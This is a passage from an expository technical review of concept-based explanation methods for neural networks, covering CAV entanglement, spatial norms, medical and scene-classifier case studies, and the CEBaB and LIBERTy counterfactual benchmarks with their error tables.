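Nicolson and colleagues compared the CAVs by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The CAVs for red and triangle had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for red from different training runs. Nicolson and colleagues call this *entanglement*. The CAVs for colours that exclude each other often had negative similarity, so a step towards red was also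 a step away from green and blue.

Entanglement changed the explanations. In the first version, only stripes and triangle had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles", as the class definition would suggest. In the second version, red also had a high score, although the class definition had not changed.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for red is misleading. Of 5,000 test pictures, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of them correctly. A network that required red would have missed the green and blue triangles, so red was not necessary.

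Redness may still have helped the network recognise triangles. In the second version, every red object is a triangle, so a network could treat redness as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. Suppose it gives an object 3 points for having three corners and 3 points for being red, and counts it as a triangle if it scores at least 3. This network would recognise all 2,374 striped triangles, whatever their colour, and a step towards red would raise its score, as TCAV reported. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network ignores colour. The design of Elements doesn't show this either, because a network is forced to separate colour from shape only if they occur in every combination.

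A better test would be to repaint the red striped triangles green and see whether the class score falls, as Goyal and colleagues did with their coloured bars. Another would be to draw red striped squares, which were not in the training data, and check whether the network classifies them as triangles. Nicolson and colleagues report neither test, so the high score for red could be a false positive or a correct finding.

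It is also unclear whether the mix-up between the two concepts comes from the network or from the example pictures. The positive examples for red are pictures of four red objects in shapes that the dataset allows, which in the second version means four red triangles. The linear classifier could separate these pictures from random ones by colour, by shape or by both.

Rane and colleagues ran a test in which the right answer is clearer. They trained a network to classify skin lesions, using images that did not contain the outline of a microscope lens. Then they pasted this outline into the images used for auditing, and raised its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94 across the audits. As the correlation rose, so did the importance that a linear probe assigned to the outline, reaching 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. The importance based on CAVs stayed high throughout, whether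 they fitted the CAVs in the original way or by a signal-based method. The network might react to an unfamiliar object, but it could not have learned to treat the outline as a sign of melanoma. The network was also the same in every audit, so it can't explain the rise in the probe's score.

Their own method, ICON, analyses all the listed concepts and the class labels together. Where two of them overlap, it assigns the shared part to the one that contributes more. It attributed less than 1% to the lens in the last two layers. The rule for overlaps is a convention, and it can't recover information the pictures lack. If red and triangle always occur together, no calculation on those pictures alone can determine which one the network uses.

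In another case, a network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON suggested that it relied mainly on the person's sex. To check this, Rane and colleagues trained a new network on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

Another approach is to separate the CAVs after fitting them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) does this for photographs of celebrities, where beards and neckties both appear almost only on men and their CAVs point in nearly the same direction. Altering generated faces along the necktie direction also added features such as moustaches. Pushing the two directions towards a right angle makes sense for neckties and beards, but doing the same for concepts that belong together, such as "sky" and "blue", could remove part of what the concept means.

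### Stripes on the left

When an analyst flattens a layer's grid of activations to fit a CAV, every position in the grid gets its own weights, so the CAV can mean "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes".

To check for this, Nicolson and colleagues reshape the CAV back into a grid and calculate its length at each position, which they call the *spatial norm*. If the only weights at a position are 0.3 and −0.4, the spatial norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Averaging the weights could hide a position with a large effect, because positive and negative weights would cancel. A position with a spatial norm close to zero adds almost nothing to the directional derivative.

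One set of examples had red objects only on the left, and another had them only on the right. The photographs had either the middle or the edges greyed out. The spatial norms of the resulting CAVs were high roughly where the concept had appeared. Examples without such a bias gave even spatial norms only when averaged over many runs. Each individual CAV had its own uneven pattern, which depended on the random pictures used to train it, and this is another reason not to trust a single CAV.

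The same property can help an analyst find out whether a network treats a concept differently in different places. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes that depended on position, including "striped triangles on the left". For this class, TCAV scores were high for stripes on the left and triangles on the left. For stripes and triangles on the right, the scores often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The method therefore detected the dependence on position that the researchers had built into the class. They saw a similar but weaker pattern in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

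### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a medical example. Yan and colleagues (2023) had used CAVs from a single layer to study skin-cancer diagnosis, but their data were not public, so Nicolson and colleagues trained a similar network on the public ISIC 2019 images. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen other lesion 91% of the time.

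Their list had 15 concepts. Twelve were clinical features, such as regular or irregular blood vessels, that experts had labelled in a separate set of images. The other three were possible confounders (rulers, dark corners and dark borders), which the researchers labelled themselves.

With random images as negative examples, the linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when the researchers instead used images that the experts had labelled "absent" for the feature. Accuracy for the confounders was 80 to 90%, perhaps because a ruler is easier to detect than an irregular pattern of vessels.

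The TCAV scores looked better than these accuracies suggest. Many of the clinical concepts had consistent scores across layers, whichever kind of negative example was used. Irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. An analyst who saw only the scores might well have concluded that the network uses clinical concepts the way a dermatologist does.

The similarities between the CAVs suggested otherwise. With "absent" images as negatives, the CAV for regular blood vessels was most similar to the one for *irregular* blood vessels. Their similarity was only 0.11, but the regular-vessel CAV had zero or negative similarity to the CAV for every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues think this is because both vessel CAVs used the same negative images. If so, each direction may partly mean "this lesion has visible vessels", and a high score for "irregular vessels"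 would not show that the irregularity matters to the prediction. The pattern disappeared with random negatives, but those CAVs were barely better than chance. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs can give meaningful TCAV scores. A relative CAV, trained on irregular vessels against regular ones, would test irregularity more directly.

The results for the confounders were also unclear. The spatial norms for dark corners were high in the corners in earlier layers, as they should be, but those for dark borders were high only at the top. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifiers more accurate and the TCAV scores significant in more layers, though it hardly changed the spatial norms. There was weak evidence that the network responds to dark corners. It remains unclear whether it uses rulers, which seemed to favour melanoma in one layer and count against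 it in another. The accuracy of the two ruler CAVs differed by less than 1%. The second of these layers is the last block of the ResNet-50, where each CAV can score only 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues had left this block out of their ImageNet tests for that reason.

### A horse detector trained without horses

The ruler CAV's high accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether an accurate linear classifier really detects the concept it is named after. They trained one to detect horses from the activations of a ResNet-50, then collected 50 pictures that it wrongly labelled "horse". They used these as the positive examples for a second classifier, whose training pictures therefore included no horses.

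They repeated this for 148 kinds of object and tested both classifiers for each object on the same new pictures. The ordinary classifiers were 81% accurate on average, and those whose training pictures never showed the object were 74% accurate. Presumably the second horse classifier detected things that tend to accompany horses, such as fields or fences. The average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same object was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet".

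Some of the similarity between the two directions was inevitable because the first classifier chose the pictures for the second. The 74% accuracy is stronger evidence, since the test pictures contained real horses.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose judging a CAV by other measures, including whether it responds to the part of the picture where the object is. They found that CAVs generally match their concepts better when the fitting method uses the object's location and treats all grid positions alike. But treating all positions alike prevents a CAV from representing "stripes on the left", so an analyst who wants to test for position would still need the older kind of CAV.

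### Other pictures, other directions

The choice of example pictures can matter more than the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who had obtained two very different explanations of one scene classifier, also fitted CAVs for the same 32 concepts from each of the two photo collections, using the same network and layer. The average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and −0.02 for "rock", so the two "rock" CAVs were almost perpendicular. Yet most of the classifiers used to obtain the CAVs detected their concepts well in pictures from their own collection.

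Low similarity doesn't prove that either CAV is wrong. A layer has many more activations than there are example pictures, so many directions can separate the same examples. But two directions at right angles can give opposite TCAV scores.

A method that labels single units in the network had the same problem. It gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on which of the two collections it used. For example, it labelled one unit "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

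Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the network's training data. This keeps the activations in a familiar range, but it also reproduces the training data's correlations. In the second version of Elements, such examples show red only on triangles. To avoid this, an analyst can balance the examples, as Storås and colleagues did with polyps and instruments, but the pictures then resemble the training data less closely. The better choice depends on whether she is more worried about unfamiliar pictures or about confounding, and she could try both to see whether the score changes.

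More repeatable scores, the aim of work by Wenkmann and Garreau and by Schnoor and colleagues, don't solve this problem. If the examples of red are all triangles, every run will give the same direction, which mixes red with triangular shape.

### Concepts harder to recognise than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that toilets and showers are often no easier to recognise than bathrooms, though one might expect them to be easier if a network uses them to recognise bathrooms. They used *average precision*, which is higher the better a classifier ranks pictures with a concept above those without, and adjusted it so that common and rare concepts were comparable.

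| What the classifier had to recognise | Adjusted average precision |
|---|---|
| Bathroom (the class) | 43.3% |
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |
| Bathtub | 11.1% |
| Screen door | 9.6% |

These were the five most important concepts in an existing method's explanation of "bathroom", and all were harder to recognise than the room. Over the whole collection, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For a dataset of bird species, it was 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for the species.

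Ramaswamy and colleagues go too far in arguing that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and that analysts should leave out concepts that are harder to learn than the class. Several weak clues can together identify a bathroom more reliably than any one of them, and a network might respond to smooth white curves without being able to tell a toilet from a sink. The comparison was also uneven, because the figures for scenes came from a network trained to recognise scenes, while those for concepts came from linear classifiers on another network's features. Using features from a scene network made no significant difference, however. Still, a figure of 9.6% for "screen door" is good reason to doubt that the network detects screen doors and then infers a bathroom.

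### How many concepts people can use

Some methods draw on more than 1,000 concepts, far more than anyone can keep in mind. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people missed more of the concepts and took longer as the list grew. The median time per picture was 17 seconds with 8 concepts, 28 with 16 and 46 with 32.

The participants also had to guess which of four classes the network had predicted. They ticked the concepts they saw, and the explanation turned the ticks into a score for each class. The researchers had chosen pictures for which a correct set of ticks would always lead to the network's answer. Participants were right 65% of the time with 8 concepts, 63% with 16 and 64% with 32. Another group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each class. They were right 60% of the time and took about 12 seconds per picture.

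These explanations helped people very little to predict the network's output. The explanations were weighted sums of concepts, and the participants were online workers who knew little about machine learning, so a doctor reading a chart of five TCAV scores may do better. When participants could choose the length of an explanation, and had a chart of how often each length was correct, the most popular choice was 16 concepts, picked by 33% of them.

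Keeping the list of concepts short conflicts with the need to include every concept that might matter. Rane and colleagues advise analysts to enter every concept they have labels for, because leaving one out can distort the results for the others. Their method usually gives a noticeable share to only a few concepts, so the reader still sees a short list. In simulations, it was about as accurate with 100 concepts as with 5, while the error of every other method they tested grew.

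### Altered examples

Because example pictures define the concept, someone can change an explanation without changing the network or how it classifies photographs. Brown and Kvinge (2021) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that subtle changes to the example pictures can make stripes look unimportant for classifying zebras, or corgis look important for classifying honeycombs. Changes made for one layer often worked in other layers too, and in networks of a different design.

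The threat is plausible because many people reuse the same few collections of example pictures. Accidental flaws in the pictures can also affect the results. When Brown and Kvinge added random noise to the striped pictures, the average effect of stripes on the zebra score fell from 0.90 to 0.62 in one layer of an image classifier, though it hardly changed in two others. The result of a concept test may therefore change just because its examples are of poorer quality than the network's training photographs.

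*GCAV* (2025) combines the CAVs from several layers into one, partly as a defence against manipulation. In a test that altered pictures of dots to make dots seem important for identifying zebras, the combined CAV was harder to mislead than separate ones. However, the alteration targeted a single layer, and Brown and Kvinge's results suggest that other alterations may carry over to many layers. A single answer is also convenient for the analyst, but it may hide real disagreement between the layers.

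Nicolson and colleagues recommend looking at several layers separately, comparing the CAVs of related concepts to see whether the similarities make sense, and plotting the spatial norms. They reviewed published work with CAVs in medicine and computer vision and found that almost nobody had made these checks, apart from a few who tested more than one layer. The checks take little effort and would have exposed the problem with the blood vessels. They can show that a direction probably doesn't represent the concept it is labelled with, but they can't show that the concept influences the prediction.

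## Restaurant reviews: checking explanations against human edits

The most direct way to measure a concept's influence is to change the concept in the input, as Goyal and colleagues did with their coloured bars. In 2022 it was still hard to automate turning a complaint about food into praise without changing the rest of a review, so for *CEBaB* researchers paid people to make the edits. The researchers then scored explanation methods by how closely each one predicted the resulting change in a network's output.

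### The effect of changing one concept

Let *f* be a network, *X* an input and *C* a concept that an input may or may not have. Goyal and colleagues define the *causal concept effect* (CaCE) of *C* as

*CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]*

*E* is an average over inputs, and *do* means setting the concept to 1 or 0 rather than selecting inputs that already have that value. To find the effect of "male" on a network that recognises doctors, one would ideally replace every male doctor in the photographs with a woman in the same clothes and position.

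The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which may not be true if two concepts exclude each other. The definition is also hard to apply to photographs. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, but they warn that such a model can learn the same confounding as any other network, for example by drawing cars whenever it should draw bicycles.

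*CEBaB* concentrates on single inputs, because people mostly want to know why a model gave a particular output for an actual text. Suppose that a diner's experience *u* led to the review *x*. The *individual causal concept effect* (ICaCE) of changing a concept to the value *c*′ is

*ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)*

The formula still contains an average because the diner could have described the changed meal in many ways. Nobody can observe this average, since the diner had only one meal. The researchers therefore replace it with the network's output for one edited review, *x*′:

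*estimated ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)*

Averaging these differences over all the reviews with the same change gives an estimate of the CaCE.

### The lobster and the rude waiter

*CEBaB* illustrates the idea with an invented four-star review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The review is positive about food and ambiance and negative about service, and it doesn't mention noise. If an editor changes the text to call the lobster terrible, the rating falls to 2 stars. Removing the mention of lobster lowers it to 3, and describing the waiter as friendly raises it to 5.

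Those are people's ratings. An explanation of a network has to match the change in the network's output, which is a list of probabilities for one to five stars. With invented numbers, the change from excellent to terrible lobster might look like this:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the original review | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Output for the edited review | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
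| Actual change, *a* | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| An explanation's estimate, *e* | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.05 |

The estimate has the right pattern but is only half as large as it should be. The benchmark measures the error with three distances, where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

- *L2 distance*, ‖*a* − *e*‖, depends on both direction and size. Here it is 0.41.
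- *Cosine distance*, 1 − (*a* · *e*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*e*‖), depends only on direction. Here it is 0. It would be 1 for an estimate at right angles to the actual change and 2 for one in the opposite direction.
- *Norm difference*, the absolute value of ‖*a*‖ − ‖*e*‖, depends only on size. Here it is 0.41.

The norm difference is of little use alone, because an estimate of the right size in the opposite direction would have a norm difference of 0. A method's final error is the average distance over all pairs of original and edited texts in the test.

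### From 2,299 reviews to 15,089

The researchers started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or absent, and tried to keep everything else the same. This brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for the four aspects, and five people gave it an overall star rating. The majority label matched the intended one for 99% of the edits, and a majority agreed on the star rating for 88% of the texts.

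A network trained on both a review and its edits could learn the effects of the aspects too easily, so the researchers trained the networks on 1,755 texts, each from a different original review. The table compares the average effect of an edit on people's ratings with its effect on the predictions of BERT, the main language model they tested.

| Change from negative to positive | People's ratings (stars) | BERT's predictions (stars) |
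|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranks the aspects in the same order as people do, but it responds more strongly to service and ambiance. This may be because good service tends to accompany good food in ordinary reviews, so BERT treats praise for the waiter as a sign of a good meal. A faithful explanation of BERT should give service an effect of about 1.42 stars, even though the effect for diners is 0.98.

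### Six methods and a lookup

The simplest of the six methods compared, *conditional expectation*, takes the network's average output for reviews that praise the food and subtracts its average output for reviews that criticise it. Like the coloured bars, the result can be confounded, for example if restaurants with good food also tend to have good service. The method also gives the same estimate for every review.

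The *S-Learner* is meant to separate the effects of the aspects. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from all four aspect labels, then changes one label while keeping the other three fixed. The regression uses only the labels, so it misses anything else in a review that affects the network.

The adapted version of TCAV gives one directional derivative for each star rating. *ConceptSHAP* uses the same CAVs. It reconstructs the network's output from different subsets of the concepts and credits each concept with its average contribution, using a weighting from game theory.

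Other methods delete a concept from the network's representation of a text and measure how the output changes, an approach called *concept erasure*. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) starts by training a linear classifier to detect the concept in the activations. If *w* is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, INLP replaces each text's activations *x* with

*x′ = x − (w · x)w*

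For the activations (5, 0) and the weights (0.6, 0.8), *w* · *x* is 3, and the new activations are (3.2, −2.4). Their weighted sum is zero. The same is now true for every text, so this classifier can no longer distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. Another classifier may still detect the concept in a different direction, so INLP trains a new one and repeats the step. The researchers ran ten rounds, and the classifiers' accuracy fell to chance after four or five.

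Erasure can remove more than the intended concept. If a classifier for food partly relies on words about service, deleting its direction also deletes information about service. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) argues that INLP therefore tends to overestimate effects. In its example, a political article's adjectives depend on the politician it discusses. To measure the effect of the adjectives alone, an analyst has to remove them from the representation while keeping the information about the politician.

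CausaLM does this by further training a copy of the language model with two added classifiers. The training adjusts the copy so that the first classifier fails to detect the adjectives and the second succeeds in identifying the politician. The analyst then trains a new sentiment classifier on the altered representation and compares its output with the original network's. The method needs a list of the concepts to protect, and in the restaurant test it protected only the aspect most correlated with the one it removed.

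INLP and CausaLM both estimate the effect of removing a concept, so they cannot represent a change from terrible food to excellent food.

As a baseline, the researchers used a lookup that doesn't need the network's activations. To estimate the effect of changing the lobster review to call the lobster terrible, the lookup randomly picks another original review that criticises the food and service, praises the ambiance and doesn't mention noise. It runs the network on that review and subtracts the output for the lobster review. The researchers call the substitute an *approximate counterfactual*. It may also differ from the lobster review in other ways, such as the type of restaurant and the length.

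### The lookup wins

These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better. The estimate in the random row is the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

| Method | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Lookup | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Conditional expectation | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
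| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

*CEBaB* concludes that the lookup was best at capturing both the direction and the size of effects, and that most methods could not beat it. The lookup was clearly ahead on size, but it tied on direction with INLP, whose error varied by about 0.03 between runs. The S-Learner did better than the lookup on L2 distance.

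INLP tied for first place, but its estimates of size were worse than random ones. It also failed on the language model GPT-2, where its cosine distance was 1.00, compared with 0.59 for the lookup.

### Unequal information

The methods received different information. The lookup and the S-Learner used the new value of the edited aspect and predicted labels for the other aspects. Conditional expectation used the old and new values of the edited aspect. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP used none of this, so their estimates could not depend on whether an edit made the food, for example, sound better or worse.

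*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) tested a cruder lookup that picks any review with the edited aspect's new value and ignores the other three aspects. For BERT, its cosine distance was 0.62, compared with 0.58 for the full lookup in the same test. Most of the full lookup's success on direction therefore came from information about which way the aspect had changed.

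INLP may have done well on direction because the original review often indicates which way the rating will move. If a review praises the food, deleting the praise should lower the rating, and replacing it with criticism should lower it further. INLP's estimate, which reflects deletion, then has the right direction but is too small for the replacement.

TCAV was also at a disadvantage because the researchers trained each CAV to separate reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. The CAV for food therefore means something like "talks about food", and a step along it doesn't make the description of the food more or less favourable. One would expect a cosine distance of 1.00 from such a direction. A CAV trained to separate praise from criticism might have done better.

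Even with a good CAV, TCAV would measure something different from the effect of an edit. A directional derivative measures the response to a tiny step in one layer, whereas changing "excellent" to "terrible" is a large step that affects every layer. A network that already gives five stars a probability near 1 will hardly respond to slightly warmer praise, though it might take off three stars for a bad meal. TCAV's errors are consistent with this. If a method always estimated no change, its L2 distance and norm difference would both equal the size of the actual change. TCAV's were nearly equal, at 0.82 and 0.78, so its estimates were probably close to zero. They may still have been correct measurements of local sensitivity, but they predicted the effects of edits poorly.

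### How good are the edits?

The human edits only approximate a change to a single concept. In one pair from the benchmark, annotators labelled "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" negative for ambiance, while most of them thought "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" expressed no opinion on ambiance. The second text met its goal, so the pair counts as a change in ambiance, but the editor had also reversed the overall verdict, from one star to five. Editors almost always changed the label they were supposed to change, but the 99% figure doesn't measure whether they changed anything else.

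In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal. Most of these pairs received ratings within one star of each other, a difference *CEBaB* treats as minor. It may well be minor for averages over hundreds of reviews, but the benchmark scores each review separately, and one star is about as large as the average effect of service. Even a perfect explanation method would therefore have some error, and the size of that error is unknown.

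### Learning from edits

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used edited reviews to train an explanation method, which the original comparison had not done. They trained a copy of the network to match the original's output on ordinary reviews. They also trained the copy to take an unedited review with a marker for a change, such as "make the service positive", and give the output that the original network gives for the edited version. In a second variant, they replaced part of the copy's activations with those from another review that has the desired value of the concept, instead of adding a marker.

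The version with markers had an error (L2 distance) of 0.45 for BERT when trained on human edits, and 0.63 when Wu and colleagues replaced those edits with substitutes found by a lookup. The best earlier method, the S-Learner, had an error of 0.74. Adding the human edits to its training data lowered that only to 0.73, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Wu and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-3 to write the edits. One network's L2 distance was 0.49 when the prompt contained human edits as examples and 0.76 when it contained looked-up substitutes.

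Gat and colleagues made machine-written edits their main method. The analyst first draws a graph of which concepts influence which others. Then she asks a language model to change one concept in a text while keeping fixed any others that could confound the comparison. For the lobster review, she would ask it to make the service positive without changing the food, ambiance or noise. She runs the network on both texts and subtracts one output from the other. She never needs the network's activations, so she can reuse the same edits for any number of networks.

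They also trained a better lookup. It places reviews in a space where each review lies close to its machine-written counterfactuals and far from texts in which the wrong concept has changed. It then picks the nearest review with the desired value, which is up to 1,000 times faster than generating a new text. The table gives errors averaged over the three distances and five networks, two of which are versions of the language model Llama 2.

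| Source of the counterfactual | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Lookup in the trained space | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Lookup by aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Written edits roughly halved the error of the original lookup. Using ten texts instead of one helped every method, and ten random reviews with the right new value had a lower error (0.54) than a single review matched on all four aspects (0.58). This suggests that much of the original lookup's error came from irrelevant features of the single review, such as its length or style, so the baseline that beat most of the methods in 2022 was easy to improve.

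Gat and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for counterfactuals. They call a method *order-faithful* if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always have this property, whereas a hidden confounder can make any method that uses only observed data rank changes wrongly. The proof assumes that the counterfactuals are right on average, meaning that the network's expected output for them equals its expected output after a real intervention. A language model's edits may not satisfy this assumption.

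Written edits could also have low errors because language models edit in the same style as people. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, argue that both change as few words as they can, so a test against human edits rewards methods for imitating human editors. Two of these researchers had also worked on the study by Gat and colleagues. When the *LIBERTy* team tested against simulated counterfactuals instead, lookups beat the edits written by language models. The objection is strongest for T5 and for the networks that Wu and colleagues trained, since they learned from thousands of edits by the same pool of crowdworkers who wrote the test edits. It is weaker for ChatGPT without examples, which came within 0.04 of T5 although its prompt contained no human edits to imitate.

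## CVs, symptoms and test questions: which concepts move a language model

Human edits only approximate counterfactuals, because nobody knows everything that influenced a real text. In *LIBERTy*, Toker and colleagues avoided this problem by using synthetic texts. They wrote equations that determine the facts about an imaginary job applicant, nurse or patient, and had the language model GPT-4o turn those facts into text. To produce a counterfactual, they changed one fact, recalculated the facts that depend on it and had GPT-4o write the text again.

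### One applicant, two CVs

The equations form a *structural causal model*, which has a rule for calculating each concept from its causes and some random noise. For the CVs, a program draws gender, race and age group at random and then calculates education:

*education = 0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3*

Gender is coded 0 for women and 1 for men, race 0 to 3 for Black, Hispanic, White and Asian, age group 0 to 2, and education 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Gender affects education, which affects socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering and certificates. The applicant's label (not recommended, potential hire or recommended) depends on education, work experience, volunteering and certificates, so gender affects it only through education.

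These rules are crude, and coding race as a number imposes a ranking on racial groups. Toker and colleagues argue that the test is still valid because an explanation has to match the network it explains, regardless of how the network's inputs were generated.

One of their applicants is a 41-year-old Black woman with a high-school education, nine years of experience and low socioeconomic status, who wants a job in digital marketing. Suppose an analyst wants the counterfactual in which she is a man. The procedure has three steps:

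1. Keep the noise from the original. With a real text, the analyst would have to infer it, but here the program recorded it.
2. Set gender to 1. Race and age stay the same because they don't depend on gender.
3. Recalculate everything that does depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the new CV.

With invented noise values, the recalculation looks like this:

| Concept | Noise | Original (woman) | Counterfactual (man) |
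|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.1 | 0.3: high school | 0.7: bachelor's degree |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.1 | 0.35: low | 0.8: medium |
| Work experience | 0.1 | 0.6: 6 to 10 years | 0.9: 6 to 10 years |
| Volunteering | −0.3 | −0.3: none | 0.2: none |
| Certificates | 0.1 | 0.25: none | 0.4: none |
| Label | 0 | 0.3: not recommended | 0.6: potential hire |

The man has a degree because men get more education in this invented world. A human editor who changed only the pronouns would have missed this effect of gender on education.

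A CV also has a structure and a voice, so the program gives GPT-4o a *template* (an outline based on a real personal statement) and a *persona* (here, a marketer who once paused dinner to explain a test she was running). The counterfactual uses the same template and persona. Toker and colleagues also switch off the randomness in GPT-4o's choice of words, so that the same instructions should always give the same text. They call the result a *structural counterfactual*, which is exact only for CVs written by GPT-4o.

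In the published pair of CVs, the lists of facts differ only in this applicant's socioeconomic status, which changes from low to medium. Both CVs open with the same sentence and tell the story about dinner, but only the second mentions leading teams. If a network rates applicants higher for leadership, the benchmark will count that increase as an effect of socioeconomic status.

Thirteen people checked samples of the texts. They found that 94% of the intended facts were stated or implied, though only 85% in the CVs, and rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility.

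### Nurses, patients and five networks

The other two datasets have the same design. In one, a nurse talks to someone from human resources, and the network predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. Toker and colleagues adapted the causes from a study of nurses in Minnesota. In the other, a patient describes symptoms in a forum post, and the network predicts whether the patient has migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Here the disease, which is the label, causes the symptoms. The texts average more than 300 words, and each dataset has between 932 and 1,317 test pairs.

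The researchers trained three fairly small language models (DeBERTa, T5 and a version of Qwen-2.5) on 1,500 texts from each dataset. They gave two larger models, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, written instructions instead of training them.

Five of the eight explanation methods use *matching*, like the lookup in the restaurant test. To estimate the effect of changing the applicant to a man, a matching method searches existing CVs for men who resemble her. It averages the network's outputs for the three closest and subtracts the output for her own CV. The five methods differ in how they measure resemblance:

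- *Approx* looks for the same predicted values on all the other concepts and accepts one mismatch if it must.
- *ConVecs* compares the predicted probabilities of those values, which keeps information about borderline cases.
- *ST Match* and *PT Match* compare the texts' activations in two general-purpose language models.
- *FT Match*, or fine-tuned matching, compares activations in a DeBERTa model that the researchers first trained to predict the dataset's label.

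In the sixth method, another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edits the text. The seventh, LEACE, erases a concept from the activations as INLP does, but in a single calculation designed to change the rest as little as possible. It needs concepts that can be absent, so the researchers used it only for symptoms. They used the last method, ConceptSHAP, only to rank concepts by overall importance.

### Size and order

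*Error distance* is the average of the three distances used for the restaurant reviews. It penalises a method that ranks the concepts correctly but reports their effects on the wrong scale. Toker and colleagues therefore turned order-faithfulness into a score. Gat and colleagues had defined it as a property that a method has or lacks.

Suppose that changing an applicant's gender changes the probabilities of the three labels by (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and changing her age changes them by (−0.1, 0.1, 0), a difference of (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). An explanation estimates (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1) for gender and (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2) for age, a difference of (−0.3, 0.4, −0.1). Two of the three signs in the differences agree, so order-faithfulness is 0.67 for this pair of changes, even though the gender estimates are too large for two of the three labels. Random signs would score about 0.5 on average.

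| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FT Match | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE comes last partly because of where the researchers could use it. On the same data and the same three small networks, Gemini's edits do not do much better, averaging 0.59 and 0.47.

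Fine-tuned matching also had an advantage. It measures resemblance with a DeBERTa trained to predict the label, and one of the networks it had to explain was another DeBERTa trained for the same task. Its error for that network was 0.16, against 0.34 for ConVecs. For GPT-4o the errors were similar, at 0.48 for fine-tuned matching and 0.52 for ConVecs. An analyst explaining a large commercial model should expect results closer to those for GPT-4o.

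In the overall rankings of concepts, fine-tuned matching again did best, ordering about 84% of pairs correctly. ConceptSHAP, which relies on CAVs, ordered 41% correctly, below the 50% expected from a random order. Race, which may be the concept an auditor cares about most, was among the three most influential concepts when GPT-4o judged CVs, but neither fine-tuned matching nor Gemini's edits ranked it in the top three.

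### Why edits won on reviews and lost here

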